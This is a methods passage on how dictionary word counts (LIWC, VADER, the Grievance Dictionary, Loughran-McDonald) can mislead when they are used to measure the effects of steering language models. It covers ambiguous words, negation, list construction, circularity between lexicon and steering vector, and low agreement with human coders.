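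Dadfar counted "shimmer" and related words such as "flicker" in 70 pairs of runs, each with one steered run and one unsteered run. The change in this count correlated at 0.36 with the change in how much the size of the model's activations varied during a run. Dadfar takes this as evidence that the model's descriptions of itself track what is going on inside it.

Most pairs, however, showed zero or almost zero change in the count, so a minority of runs must supply most of the evidence. Dadfar sees the zeros as part of the finding, since the word appears only when the activations become more variable. The correlation also held up after removing outliers (0.43) and when using ranks instead of raw values (0.39). Those checks make it unlikely that one or two extreme runs explain the whole correlation, but they don't show how many runs do. It would be clearer to report separately how many pairs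 contain any "shimmer" words and whether, among those pairs, higher counts go with more variable activations. If only 15 of the 70 pairs changed, the correlation would mostly compare 15 runs with the other 55.

The "shimmer" counts are also not adjusted for length. Dadfar argues that a model that examines itself more deeply writes more, so length is part of the effect. That may be true, but anything else that lengthens a run will also raise the count. Dadfar tested ten control words, including "the" and "and", against five measures of activation in 50 unsteered runs. Of the 50 correlations, 16 were nominally significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. "The" had a correlation of 0.65 with one measure, higher than that of any of the model's introspective words. In response, Dadfar divided that measure by the number of tokens.

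Most of the significant control correlations involved that one measure, which the "shimmer" result isn't based on. But the control test covered only unsteered runs. Counting "the" in the same 70 pairs would easily show whether a word with no introspective meaning gives as strong a result.

### Breaking a score down by word

Since a lexicon score is a sum, researchers can print its terms. A word shift is a list or chart of how much each word contributed to the difference between two texts, with the largest contributions first. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) extends the method to many kinds of score, and warns that reducing texts to a single number is "often conceptually perilous". Here is an invented example for an anger lexicon, in matches per 1,000 words:

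| Word | Unsteered | Steered | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| critical | 2.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| hate | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| angry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All other listed words | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 7.0 | +3.0 |

The score rises by 75%, entirely because of the word "critical". Without that word, the total is 2.0 in both conditions. The researcher can't tell from the table whether the model is criticizing people or talking about critical infrastructure, but can use it to choose which sentences to read.

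Weighted averages need a small adjustment. The fractions $p_w$, taken over the rated words, add up to 1 in both texts, so subtracting the unsteered average from every rating leaves the total difference unchanged:

$$S_1 - S_0 = \sum_w (s_w - S_0)(p_{w,1} - p_{w,0})$$

This form shows that a positive word can lower a score. If the unsteered text averages 7 on LabMT's scale, using a word rated 6.5 more often lowers the average.

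Yes/no matches are harder to divide by phrase, because one response may contain several listed phrases. Researchers can report how many responses each phrase flags on its own. With VADER, they can break down the total before the code rescales it.

A researcher who sees the result, deletes the words that look wrong and reruns the comparison can push the score in either direction. It is safer to inspect the breakdown on one set of prompts, settle on a final word list, and then test it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

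Researchers who disagree about word frequency have recommended word shifts. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, 2014) reports, from ratings of 100,000 words in ten languages, that both common and rare words lean positive. David Garcia, Antonios Garas and Frank Schweitzer objected that positivity does depend on frequency. They wanted to compare ratings with the logarithm of a word's frequency instead of its rank (1 for the most common word, 2 for the next), because ranks lose information.

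In *Reply to Garcia et al*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) replied that they had only called the bias "strongly" and "largely" independent of frequency. They also defended using ranks and objected that their critics had used an unsuitable set of words. For English words in Google Books, the critics' approach gave a rank-order correlation of 0.201 between positivity and frequency. Dodds and colleagues' approach gave −0.013 between positivity and rank. Since more common words have lower rank numbers, this negative correlation also means that more common words are happier, though only very slightly.

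This gap reflects a difference in word lists. The critics used a list merged from several sources, including Twitter, so it contained "lolz" and "tweeps" and missed many ordinary rare words. Dodds and colleagues used the 5,000 most common words in Google Books itself. The reply also discusses rank versus log frequency at length, but that choice can't explain the gap. A rank-order correlation depends only on the order of the words, which is the same for both measures except that the direction is reversed.

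Both sides agree on checking the words behind a score. Dodds and colleagues urge readers to question any word-based score that comes without a breakdown. On a teaching page about the pager study, *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, Garcia suggests using word shift graphs or word clouds, or reading through the text.

A lexicon's entries are a poor guide to the scores it will produce. LIWC has more negative entries than positive ones, but the balance of matches in a text depends on how often the model uses each word. A neutral answer may therefore score well above or below zero, so a positive score on steered text is weak evidence that steering had an effect unless the researcher has also scored the unsteered baseline with the same list.

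## Words with several meanings, negation and context

A breakdown by word shows which words changed a score, but not how the model used them. The count includes a word from the lexicon even when it has a different sense, follows "not" or appears in a quotation.

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured how often LIWC miscounts emotion words in this way. They took 1,000 instances of these words, half positive and half negative, from 12.7 million Facebook status updates. Three judges decided whether each word added to the positive or negative emotion of its sentence, and the majority view was treated as correct. Precision was 67.9% for the positive words and 72.8% for the negative ones, so about three in ten matches were wrong.

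The test was lenient because any contribution to the emotion was enough. The judges accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year", which is weak evidence of the writer's mood. They also found many of the decisions hard. All three agreed on 74% of the instances, compared with the 34% expected by chance.

### How a match goes wrong

One annotator then sorted 100 of the wrong matches by cause, though the published counts add up to 104. The last column of the table gives an invented example of the same kind of error in a steered model's response.

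| Error | Count | On Facebook | In a steered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | 38 | videos "to play on PS3" | "Wait ten minutes before slicing the bread." |
| Negation | 16 | "don't be afraid to fail" | "I'm not angry with you." |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "come to the play tomorrow" | "Use this kind of sandpaper." |
| Wish | 6 | wishing for more hours "to play cod" | "I wish I had happier news." |
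| Stem matches too much | 5 | "numb*" matches "number" | "Apologetics is the defense of a religion." |
| Other | 24 | sarcasm, memes, other languages | "Oh great, another meeting." |

A list of backtracking words would count the bread instruction as a model reconsidering its reasoning. A list of anger words would count "angry", and a list of cheerful words could count "kind", "happier" and "great". An asterisk, as in "numb*", stands for any ending, so a list of apology words that includes "apolog*" would count the sentence about religion.

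Words counted in the wrong sense or as the wrong part of speech make up about half of the errors, and how often they occur depends on the kind of text. In the society pages of the *New York Times*, "Miss" is often a title, but LIWC counts it as a negative word. Another lexicon has the negative stem "mar*", so it counts "married" and "marriage" as negative. Neither problem would be obvious to someone who tested the lists on a different kind of text, such as complaints about late trains.

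### Why one study found 70% precision and another 31%

Schwartz and colleagues cite a much worse result from Bantum and Owen (2009), who tested LIWC on posts to an online breast cancer support group. LIWC found most of the words that human coders had marked as emotional (recall was 0.88), but the coders had marked less than a third of the words that LIWC counted as emotional (precision was 0.31).

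Newer versions of LIWC didn't fix this. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) scored the same posts with three versions. Recall rose from 0.858 with the 2001 version to 0.904 with the 2015 version, but precision fell from 0.326 to 0.270. The 2015 version counts "like" as an emotion word only in phrases such as "I like" or "they like". Its precision for positive emotion was still only 0.211, slightly above the 0.207 of the 2007 version, which had no such rule.

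The gap between the Facebook and cancer studies probably comes partly from the different tasks their readers were given. The cancer coders looked for emotional sentences and marked the word that best captured the emotion in each. A second listed word in the same sentence could therefore count as an error even if it was also emotional, whereas the Facebook judges would have accepted both words.

Precision also depends on how common emotional words are. The cancer coders marked 1.8% of all words as emotional, and LIWC 2015 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest. If steering doubled the share of emotional words and LIWC's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 27% to 43%. A precision figure from unsteered text therefore doesn't apply to steered text, even when the lexicon's error rates are the same on both.

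### Deleting the ambiguous words

Schwartz and colleagues tried to improve LIWC by removing words with several common meanings. They scored each word $w$ by its "top sense probability":

$$\mathrm{TSP}(w) = (p_{\mathrm{mfp}} \cdot p_{\mathrm{mfs}})^2$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{mfp}}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that belong to its most frequent part of speech, and $p_{\mathrm{mfs}}$ is the share of those occurrences that have the most frequent sense. Their product is the chance that a random occurrence has that sense. The product is squared because the word must have that sense in both the lexicon and the text.

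Suppose, with invented frequencies, that "play" is a verb 70% of the time and that 60% of those uses mean having fun. Then

$$\mathrm{TSP}(\text{play}) = (0.7 \times 0.6)^2 = 0.42^2 \approx 0.18$$

Schwartz and colleagues kept only the words whose TSP was above a threshold and recalculated precision on the same 1,000 instances:

| Threshold | Precision | Matches left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 1,000 |
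| 0.10 | 71.3% | 815 |
| 0.50 | 77.3% | 471 |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | 237 |

The best threshold, 0.50, would remove "play". It cut the error rate by about 23% but lost more than half of the matches. Judging from the percentages, around 340 of the 529 lost matches had been correct. Schwartz and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for someone with millions of posts, but it is a large loss for a steering experiment with a few hundred responses.

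The stricter threshold of 0.90 didn't help. Schwartz and colleagues point out that every sense of an ambiguous word may carry the right emotion, in which case deleting it only loses good matches. A word with one dominant sense can also be a bad choice, if that sense isn't the one the lexicon's makers had in mind. TSP measures how concentrated a word's meanings are but has no information about which meaning is wanted. (The drop from 77.3% to 75.5% is also small enough to be chance.)

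The method also keeps any word for which it has no data on senses, including "lol", which Schwartz and colleagues thought could be a strong signal of emotion. The word later turned out to be one of the three that gave LIWC's positive score the wrong sign in the study of tweets by county.

### Negation rules and their mistakes

Negation looks easier to fix. The dictionary method in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* reverses the sentiment of any emotional word within three words after a negation. VADER multiplies a negated word's rating by −0.74, according to *vader setup*, the code for an R version of the tool.

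Rules that reverse the score of words after a negation handle "I don't recommend it" well, but they score "I can't recommend this enough" as negative if they include "can't". A list that counts "recommend" as positive and ignores negation scores the sentence correctly. If steering made a model more enthusiastic and it used this phrase more often, the score with the negation rule would fall. A refusal list containing "I can't" would also flag the sentence as a refusal.

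The rule can also miss a negation that is too far from the word it negates. In "I wouldn't say that the service was good", "good" is six words after "wouldn't", so a three-word rule still counts it as positive.

In *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how well such rules work. They applied the Grievance Dictionary, a weighted lexicon for 22 warning signs of violence such as threat and desperation, to Facebook posts in five languages. Their rule reduced the weight of a word near signs of negation, quotation or condemnation. This raised average precision, which measures how well a method ranks true cases above the rest, from 0.214 to 0.231, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A small language model reached 0.289 when given only the sentence and 0.356 when given the whole post.

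Context helped far more than the rule did, although 0.356 is still not very good. The gains from reading the whole post were among the largest for quoted and reported speech, where readers often can't tell from the sentence alone whose view it expresses.

### Whose anger is it?

Suppose researchers steer a model toward anger and ask it for a short story. It writes:

> "I hate every one of you," Marcus screamed, and he smashed the plate against the wall.

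When a user asks for a story about an angry character, an anger lexicon might match "hate", "screamed" and "smashed" in the model's response. The model has done what the user asked and hasn't been rude to anyone. These matches are correct if the claim is that steering makes the model write about anger, but they are false positives if the claim is that it makes the model hostile to the user.

*Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) treats this as a separate problem from labeling the text as a whole. Its classifier assigns emotions to each person in a text, including the writer. For the story above, the right output would be anger for Marcus and no emotion for the writer. Researchers who label steered stories by hand could also label the character's emotions separately from the writer's.

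Quotation causes similar miscounts. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that classifiers may flag people who quote hateful language to argue against it. A model asked why chatbots annoy people might answer, "They keep saying 'I cannot help with that' when the question is harmless." Counting phrases from the refusal list would record this as a refusal, even though the model answered the question.

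Word counts can also miss a behavior that is expressed without any listed word. Tian and Rizoiu give the example "They took everything from me. Tomorrow, they will answer for it", which is menacing but contains no obvious threat word. In 1,000 sentences with Grievance Dictionary scores at or near zero, human raters found at least a slight sign of one of the 22 constructs in 228. They rated only 27 as moderate or stronger, so most of these misses were faint or doubtful.

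### Emotional stories without emotion words

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a way to test what a lexicon measures when a text contains an emotion but none of the words for it. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short "clinical" stories that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming it, and a neutral version of each. In one story meant to evoke rage, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the same man reads the fund's statement and sees that the fund has grown by 4%.

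The stories are meant for studying emotion inside language models, including for building steering vectors. Keeman ran VADER on them to check that they contained no emotion words. VADER's scores still differed between the clinical and neutral stories (p = 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰), although none of the words it rates strongly in the stories named an emotion. The most frequent of these words were "hand" (40 occurrences), "block" (23) and "clean" (16). "Death" and "died" appeared eight times each.

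VADER did find a real difference between the clinical and neutral stories. The clinical stories describe theft and death, and their average share of negative words was nearly three times that of the neutral ones. But the scores did not show which emotion a story expressed. The median score was slightly positive for rage (0.044) and grief (0.058), and clearly negative for amazement (−0.450) and admiration (−0.190). Keeman counts six of the eight emotions as having the wrong sign. VADER also distinguished the neutral stories from a set of vivid descriptions of things like metalworking and ships. These descriptions contain no human drama, but they do contain words like "error" and "block".

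A score can mostly reflect subject matter even when the p-value is tiny. If steering made a model set more of its stories in hospitals, VADER's sentiment scores would probably change even if the stories were no sadder. Keeman warns researchers who measure behavior with VADER that its scores already differ between the clinical and neutral texts. A model that repeats details from its prompt could reproduce that difference in its answers.

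A classifier that uses context did better at detecting emotion, giving the clinical stories an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for the neutral ones. But it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the clinical stories, which is below chance, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Classifiers may also depend on keywords, so replacing a lexicon with a classifier may not solve the problem.

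### How steering changes the mix of senses

A word's count rises and falls in proportion to the sense researchers care about only if the share of uses in other senses is the same with and without steering, and there is little reason to expect this. Suppose an unsteered model writes "wait" 400 times in 1,000 responses, and 300 of these uses are to question its own reasoning. Steering raises the total to 600, but all the extra uses are instructions like "wait ten minutes". The count has gone up by half, though the model reconsiders no more often than before. If instructions instead replaced 200 of the self-corrections, reconsidering would fall by two-thirds while the count stayed at 400.

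This can happen when steering changes the topic. If the texts used to build a "patience" vector included a lot of cooking, steering with it might also produce more recipes. Similarly, more fiction would bring more angry characters, and more discussion of AI policy would bring more quoted refusals.

In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) argues that word-count errors also depend on the topic in human speech. Chen counted words of certainty, such as "absolutely" and "never", in interviews with four public commentators. A language model disagreed with the keyword label for 223 of the 547 flagged sentences (40.8%) from the investor Ray Dalio. In one, Dalio says he can be "never absolutely totally confident", and the word list counts several of those words as certainty. In another, "certain" appears in the phrase "a certain body".

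Dalio's monthly scores for negative words and certainty words correlated at 0.851, but the correlation fell to 0.206 when the language model labeled the sentences. Chen's explanation is that Dalio's gloomiest remarks are also his most abstract, and so contain more phrases like "a certain pattern". That may be true, but the fall in the correlation is poor evidence for it, because Chen's formula divides each month's total keyword count by the average length of an interview instead of the combined length of that month's interviews. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high as a month with one, in every category. This would make almost any two categories rise and fall together, and hedging words did correlate with negative words just as strongly (0.868). Two other certainty lists gave similar results, but the same error would have affected them. The 223 disputed sentences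 are better evidence, although no human checked the language model's labels.

Steering can change the mix of a word's senses without changing the topic. Suppose a vector adds 1.5 to the logit of "kind" everywhere. A text has 10 places where "kind" has a 60% chance of appearing as a noun, as in "this kind of paint", and 100 places where it has a 1% chance of appearing as an adjective, as in "a kind neighbor". Without steering, we expect six nouns and one adjective. Steering multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which raises 60% to 87% and 1% to 4.3%, so we expect 8.7 nouns and 4.3 adjectives. The adjective's share of the total rises from 14% to 33% because the noun was already so likely that its probability could not increase much. The total count rises from 7 to 13, which understates the change in the adjective, the sense that matters here.

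TSP can't detect any of this, because it comes from general collections of English and gives a word the same value in steered and unsteered text. Researchers have to read the word in their own model's responses. In the first "wait" example, they could take 100 uses from each condition, shuffle them and have someone mark the self-corrections without knowing which responses were steered. If that person marked 75 of the unsteered uses and 50 of the steered ones, the researchers would estimate 300 self-corrections in each condition (0.75 × 400 and 0.50 × 600). The standard errors are roughly 17 and 30, so this sample could miss a modest change in reconsidering, but it would be enough to show that the 50% rise in the count was misleading.

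## How a word list is made and how it can favor the steering

Many wrong matches come from how the list was made, because each choice its makers face can cause a different kind of error. Also, when researchers count the same words they used to build the steering vector, the score can rise even if the vector changed only the model's vocabulary.

### From experts to a finished list

The Grievance Dictionary, the threat lexicon that Tian and Rizoiu tested, is a useful example because its makers published every step. In *The Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) first asked 21 threat assessment experts what they look for in a threatening text. The lead author sorted the answers into 79 categories and kept 22 that a word list could plausibly capture. Some of what the experts look for has no vocabulary, such as the number of messages a person sends, which didn't make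 the final list. A refusal lexicon has a similar gap, since no particular word shows that a model has answered a different question without saying so.

Next, 13 PhD students wrote down every word they associated with each category, for a total of 1,951 words. People think of obvious words first, and students may not phrase threats the way people who make threats do. A researcher who writes a refusal list from memory can also miss the phrases a newer model tends to use.

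The team then expanded the list to 24,322 words. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from the contexts in which words appear. Expansion can add relevant words that nobody thought of, but it can also add words with the opposite meaning, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts.

To remove bad candidates, 2,318 people rated from 0 to 10 how well the words fit their categories. The raters saw each word without a sentence around it. "Watch" is one of the published examples for the category "fixation", although a chat model probably uses the word more often about films.

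The makers then averaged the ratings of words with the same stem, such as "friendly" and "friends". Grouping words by stem can merge words that mean different things, such as "odd" and "odds", or "bitter" and "bitters" (Loughran and McDonald, 2011, *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*).

The last choice is how to use the ratings. Keeping words rated 7 or higher leaves 3,643 entries, while a cutoff of 5 leaves 7,588. The stricter cutoff misses more true cases, and the looser one usually adds false matches. A third option is to keep all 20,502 entries and use the ratings as weights. Trying all three versions and reporting only the best one gives a researcher three chances to find an effect.

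Researchers can also learn a list from labeled text. In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) chose positive and negative words according to how stock prices reacted. Their lists predicted price movements in new data better than Loughran and McDonald's did. This method can find words that experts overlook, but it also picks up any word that is correlated with the label. If most of the labeled refusals were answers to chemistry questions, a learned "refusal" list could consist mostly of chemical names.

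Translating a word list adds further errors. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) used a lexicon machine-translated from English. They warn that nobody adjusted the ratings for the new languages, so a Javanese word keeps the rating that English speakers gave its English equivalent. A fixed list also misses many word forms in languages such as Basque, which attach long strings of endings to a root.

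### A general list applied to company reports

The standard example of a word list failing on a new kind of text comes from Loughran and McDonald's study of 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Finance researchers had measured the tone of such texts with the Harvard list, a set of negative words developed for psychology and sociology.

Loughran and McDonald counted 73.8% of the Harvard list's matches as words that aren't usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice" (as in "vice-president"). Some of these errors only add noise, but others are concentrated in particular industries and could make those industries' reports look unusually negative. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the negative matches in one mining company's report, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among drug companies.

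"Kill", "fatal" and "abort" are ordinary words in answers about software, so a vector that made a coding assistant's answers more technical could raise their negative-emotion score.

Loughran and McDonald wrote their own list of 2,337 negative words after examining every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports. Companies that used more of these words had lower stock returns in the four days from the filing date (t = −2.64). Use of the negative words on the Harvard list had no significant relationship with returns (t = −1.35).

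The 73.8% figure depends on the two researchers' judgment of which words are negative. Stock returns are a more independent check, but a weak one. The full statistical model explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns, and counts from the new list were not significantly related to returns when the researchers used only the section where managers discuss results.

A different weighting rescued the Harvard list. The weight of a word in a document was

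$$w = \frac{1+\ln f}{1+\ln a}\,\ln\frac{N}{d}$$

where $f$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $a$ is the average count per word there, $N$ is the number of documents and $d$ is the number that contain the word. The logarithm of $f$ reduces the effect of repetition, and the last factor is close to zero for a word that nearly every document contains. With these weights, the two lists performed almost identically (t = −3.16 for Harvard and −3.11 for the new list). Much of the Harvard list's trouble therefore came from a few very common words.

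This weighting can hide an effect of steering. Suppose "wonderful" appears in 2 of 100 unsteered responses and in all 100 steered ones. The last factor is ln 50, or 3.9, if it is calculated from the unsteered responses, but ln(200/102), or 0.67, if it is calculated from all 200. The vector has made the word common, so the formula gives it much less weight. Researchers who use these weights should calculate $N/d$ from separate, unsteered text.

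### Thirty-seven scores and one hypothesis

The choice of list can also decide the conclusion. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, for which they scored all 2,246,177 articles the *New York Times* published from June 1980 to January 2006. They used eight ready-made dictionaries, which gave 37 different scores. For each score, they tested whether unusually positive or negative news helped predict unusually high or low approval of the US president.

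Nine of the 37 scores were significant at the 5% level, with p-values across all 37 ranging from below 0.001 to 1.000. LIWC's positive-emotion score predicted approval (p = 0.001), but its negative-emotion score didn't (p = 0.984). A researcher could therefore have published either conclusion by choosing which score to report. If news sentiment had no effect and the 37 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 85%.

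Article length also predicted approval. Chan and colleagues suggest that newspapers write longer articles about important issues. Many of the scores grow with length, so the team divided six of the nine significant scores by article length, and only one remained significant. That score counts words about harm, nearly all of them about war and conflict, and the researchers think it measures how much conflict was in the news rather than the tone of the coverage.

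The median correlation between two positive scores was only 0.067, but the positive and negative scores from one dictionary correlated at 0.85. This was apparently because both were raw counts, which rise with text length.

Part of this spread comes from including scores that nobody designed to measure sentiment, such as one for how vivid the words are. But Chan and colleagues note that earlier studies had used most of the scores to measure news sentiment. They also had no correct answer to compare with, so their experiment can't show which of the 37 results were wrong. They make four recommendations:

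1. Choose a dictionary designed for the task, and check it for words that indicate a topic.
2. Validate it again on the text being studied.
3. Check whether length affects the score or the outcome.
4. Don't test the same hypothesis with several dictionaries.

The fourth recommendation covers the common practice of repeating an analysis with a second dictionary as a robustness check. Chan and colleagues object that two dictionaries often measure different things and may agree only because both scores depend on text length.

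A steering researcher who chooses a list after reading the steered outputs has even more freedom, because they can pick individual words. Suppose steering does nothing, and each of 200 candidate words appears in 10% of responses whether or not the model is steered. The researcher reads 50 responses from each condition and keeps the ten words that favor the steered ones most. By chance alone, those ten words will have roughly 87 matches in the steered responses and 26 in the others. In 50 new responses from each condition, the same words should have about 50 matches per condition. This can happen to an honest researcher, because words that appear more often in the steered text will seem like good signs of the behavior.

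### Counting the words that built the vector

Even a list chosen in advance can favor the steering if it shares words with the vector. This happens in four steps:

1. A researcher builds a "cheerful" vector from the model's activations on words such as "happy" and "wonderful".
2. Those activations partly encode the words themselves, so adding the vector can make the model more likely to write them.
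3. The researcher counts the same words in the steered text.
4. The count rises, and the researcher concludes that the model has become more cheerful.

But the vector may only have promoted its own ingredients. Counting close relatives, such as "happiness", causes much the same problem.

In the simplest case, success is certain. Some models, including GPT-2-XL, use the same row of numbers to read a token and to calculate its logit. Let $e_t$ be the row for a target word and $e_s$ the row for another word, and let the steering vector be $v = e_t - e_s$. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ just before the output, and we again leave aside the rescaling, the target's logit gains this much on the other word's:

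$$\alpha v \cdot e_t - \alpha v \cdot e_s = \alpha\, v \cdot (e_t - e_s) = \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

This is positive for any two different rows and any positive $\alpha$. The vector would favor "spoon" over "Tuesday" just as reliably as "love" over "hate", so a test that compares the two words can't fail. At earlier layers the result isn't guaranteed, but the vector may still push the model toward the target word.

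In an early example from 2023, Turner and colleagues built a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". The nine words they counted included "wedding" and "weddings", so the jump in matching completions partly reflects the model repeating the word used to build the vector. They also found that the model became better at predicting wedding-related text, but they had used the same nine words to decide which text was wedding-related.

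The overlap does less harm here than it would with an emotion, because a text that keeps mentioning weddings probably is about weddings. Turner and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge whether completions were about other target topics, and relevance rose by 5 to 20% for every topic except art. Counting only words that weren't in the prompt, such as "bride" and "honeymoon", would have been a simple improvement to the wedding test.

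### A vector built from a sentiment lexicon

Laurent and colleagues built their vectors directly from the NRC-VAD lexicon, so testing the steering by counting that lexicon's words would have been especially circular. NRC-VAD rates words from 0 to 1 for pleasantness. The researchers took the difference of means between words rated above 0.8 and words rated below 0.2. They made one vector from English words only and another from words in 11 languages, then tested both on three models with 1,000 neutral prompts in each language.

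The lexicon used to build the vector played no part in the scoring. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment of each response, and a separate program identified its language. A response counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and was in the language of the prompt. Laurent and colleagues rejected lexicon scoring because words take many forms in some of their languages and word lists handle context poorly.

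A text full of positive words can still sway an LLM judge, and the researchers didn't measure fluency in any depth. But the vectors probably did more than promote the listed words, because Gemma 3 reached a 90.7% success rate in German with the vector built from English words. Those responses had to be in German, so they can't have succeeded by repeating the English list, though the vector may have promoted German translations of its words.

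The exact success rates are somewhat uncertain. For each model, language and type of vector, the researchers tried three sets of layers and reported the one with the highest success rate. When they checked the judge by hand, one researcher agreed with it on 145 of 150 English responses, but a native speaker agreed on only 117 of 150 Javanese ones. Small differences between the two vectors in Javanese therefore mean little.

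### Keeping the list and the vector apart

The first safeguard is to fix the list, cutoff, weights and scoring rule before generating the test responses. The list's version matters too, since University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* notes that versions after 2018 include some abbreviations that earlier ones left out. Researchers can still adapt a list to their model by reading unsteered responses, as long as they stop changing it before the test.

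Researchers can also hold out some of the words, for example by splitting a lexicon at random, building the vector from one half and counting both halves separately. Suppose the first half rises from 2 to 6 matches per 1,000 words and the held-out half from 2 to 2.5. The full lexicon would show a rise from 4 to 8.5, but 4 of the extra 4.5 matches come from words used to build the vector. Related forms need to stay in the same half, or the researcher may build the vector from "happy" and then count "happily" as a held-out word. Synonyms are harder to separate, because a model is likely to represent "happy" and "glad" in similar ways.

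A third safeguard is to remove telltale words from the prompts that build the vector. Wang and colleagues did this in AutoLexSteer, which builds vectors that steer a model from one word to another. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they asked the model to guess each word from clues. The clues for "bank" were "money, finance, teller, account", and the clues for "treasury" were "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The vector is the difference of means for the two kinds of prompt.

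For each pair of words, a language model wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, and four filters reduced them to about 130:

- The first removed pairs whose clues included either answer, a form of it, a near-synonym or a vague word such as "thing". It also removed pairs whose lists differed too much in length.
- The second used GPT-4o to check for leaked answers and clues that didn't fit.
- The third removed pairs if a simple classifier couldn't tell the two sides apart from the model's activations.
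- The fourth merged near-duplicates.

The check for near-synonyms catches only exact synonyms. It applies a threshold of 0.7 to a similarity score of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two meanings in WordNet. Words that share a meaning score 1, and all others score at most 0.5. "Conviction" and "faith" therefore remained as clues for "belief". For vectors that target behaviors, Wang and colleagues turned the check off because it removed useful clues such as "truthful" for "honest". Counting "truthful" in the output of that honesty vector would be circular. Wang and colleagues scored the output with an LLM judge instead.

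Filtering the prompts also can't remove the answer from the model's activations. The researchers prompt the model to guess a word and record its activations at the last token, where it is probably about to write "bank". That suits their goal of making the model write "bank", but a researcher who wanted to change a behavior would still need to check which words the vector promotes.

Wang and colleagues compared their clue-based vectors with simpler ones, made by subtracting one word's input embedding (the row of numbers a model uses to read the word) from another's. They added both kinds at the same middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts that suited the target word, the judge gave the clue-based vectors an average of 1.28 out of 2 and the embedding vectors 0.43. So a vector built from a word won't necessarily work at a middle layer. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength for the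 clue-based vectors, which may have put the embedding vectors at a disadvantage. But when they tuned the embedding vectors separately, no setting worked well.

The target word appears in four of their five published examples for the embedding vectors and in all five for the clue-based ones. By word count, the two methods would have looked almost equally good on these examples, although most of the embedding vectors' sentences are confused. With the embedding vector for "bank", for example, the model wrote that the government had moved public reserves to the "bank of the river, away from the rising flood".

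Wang and colleagues also tested their vectors on held-out words. For example, they built a vector toward "guilt" from words such as "shame" and "regret", then tried it on prompts that would normally lead to "remorse". Across 15 target words, such vectors scored 0.59 on held-out words, compared with 0.79 on the words used to build them and 0.23 on unrelated prompts. The vectors therefore worked from some new starting points. But each vector's target word stayed the same, so this test does not replace holding out the words that a researcher counts.

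The last safeguard is to repeat the count with a second list that other people made in a different way. This is reasonable if the researcher names both lists in advance, reports both results and uses the second only to check whether the effect depends on the words used to build the vector. Reporting only the more favorable list would conflict with Chan and colleagues' fourth recommendation.

The second list also has to differ enough from the first. Nearly half of Loughran and McDonald's negative words are also on the expanded Harvard list, and scores from the two lists correlated at 0.70 in their sample. It is best to remove from the second list any word used to build the vector, and then check that enough matches remain to detect a change.

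## How well dictionary scores agree with people and surveys

Two word lists can give similar scores that don't match how people read the texts, so social scientists also compare dictionary scores with human judgments of whole texts. Agreement is usually poor for single texts and often better for averages over many texts. This difference matters because steering researchers nearly always compare averages.

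### Dutch economic news

In *What's the Tone?*, Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) tested seven dictionary methods on Dutch economic news from February to early July 2015. Five were ready-made tools, including the Dutch version of LIWC. The other two were a list of 65 words about hope and fear, chosen for economic news, and the single word "recession". Student coders had rated 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles by how positive or negative they were about the economy.

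Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The usual standard is 0.80, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The coders reached 0.80 with one another on headlines and 0.69 on articles. The best dictionary tools reached only 0.25 on headlines (Polyglot) and 0.35 on articles (LIWC). Combining four of the tools gave 0.30 and 0.32. "Recession" appeared in just six headlines, and the coders had rated only two of those as negative.

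When LIWC labeled a headline negative, it was right 62% of the time, but it detected only 19% of the negative headlines. Polyglot detected 37% of them and was right 48% of the time. The ready-made tools also disagreed with one another, with alphas of 0.07 to 0.36 on full articles. Two researchers using different tools on the same articles could therefore reach different conclusions, as happened with the 37 sentiment scores for the *New York Times*.

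A larger dictionary didn't necessarily help. On full articles, the 65-word list did about as well as Polyglot's far larger dictionary (0.25 and 0.26). But on headlines, which rarely contain any of the 65 words, the list reached only 0.07.

Part of the disagreement arose because the coders judged what a text said about the economy, while the dictionaries scored every word in it. The test was lenient in another respect, because the researchers left out articles that didn't evaluate the economy. These were about three-quarters of the total, and in ordinary use a dictionary would have scored them too.

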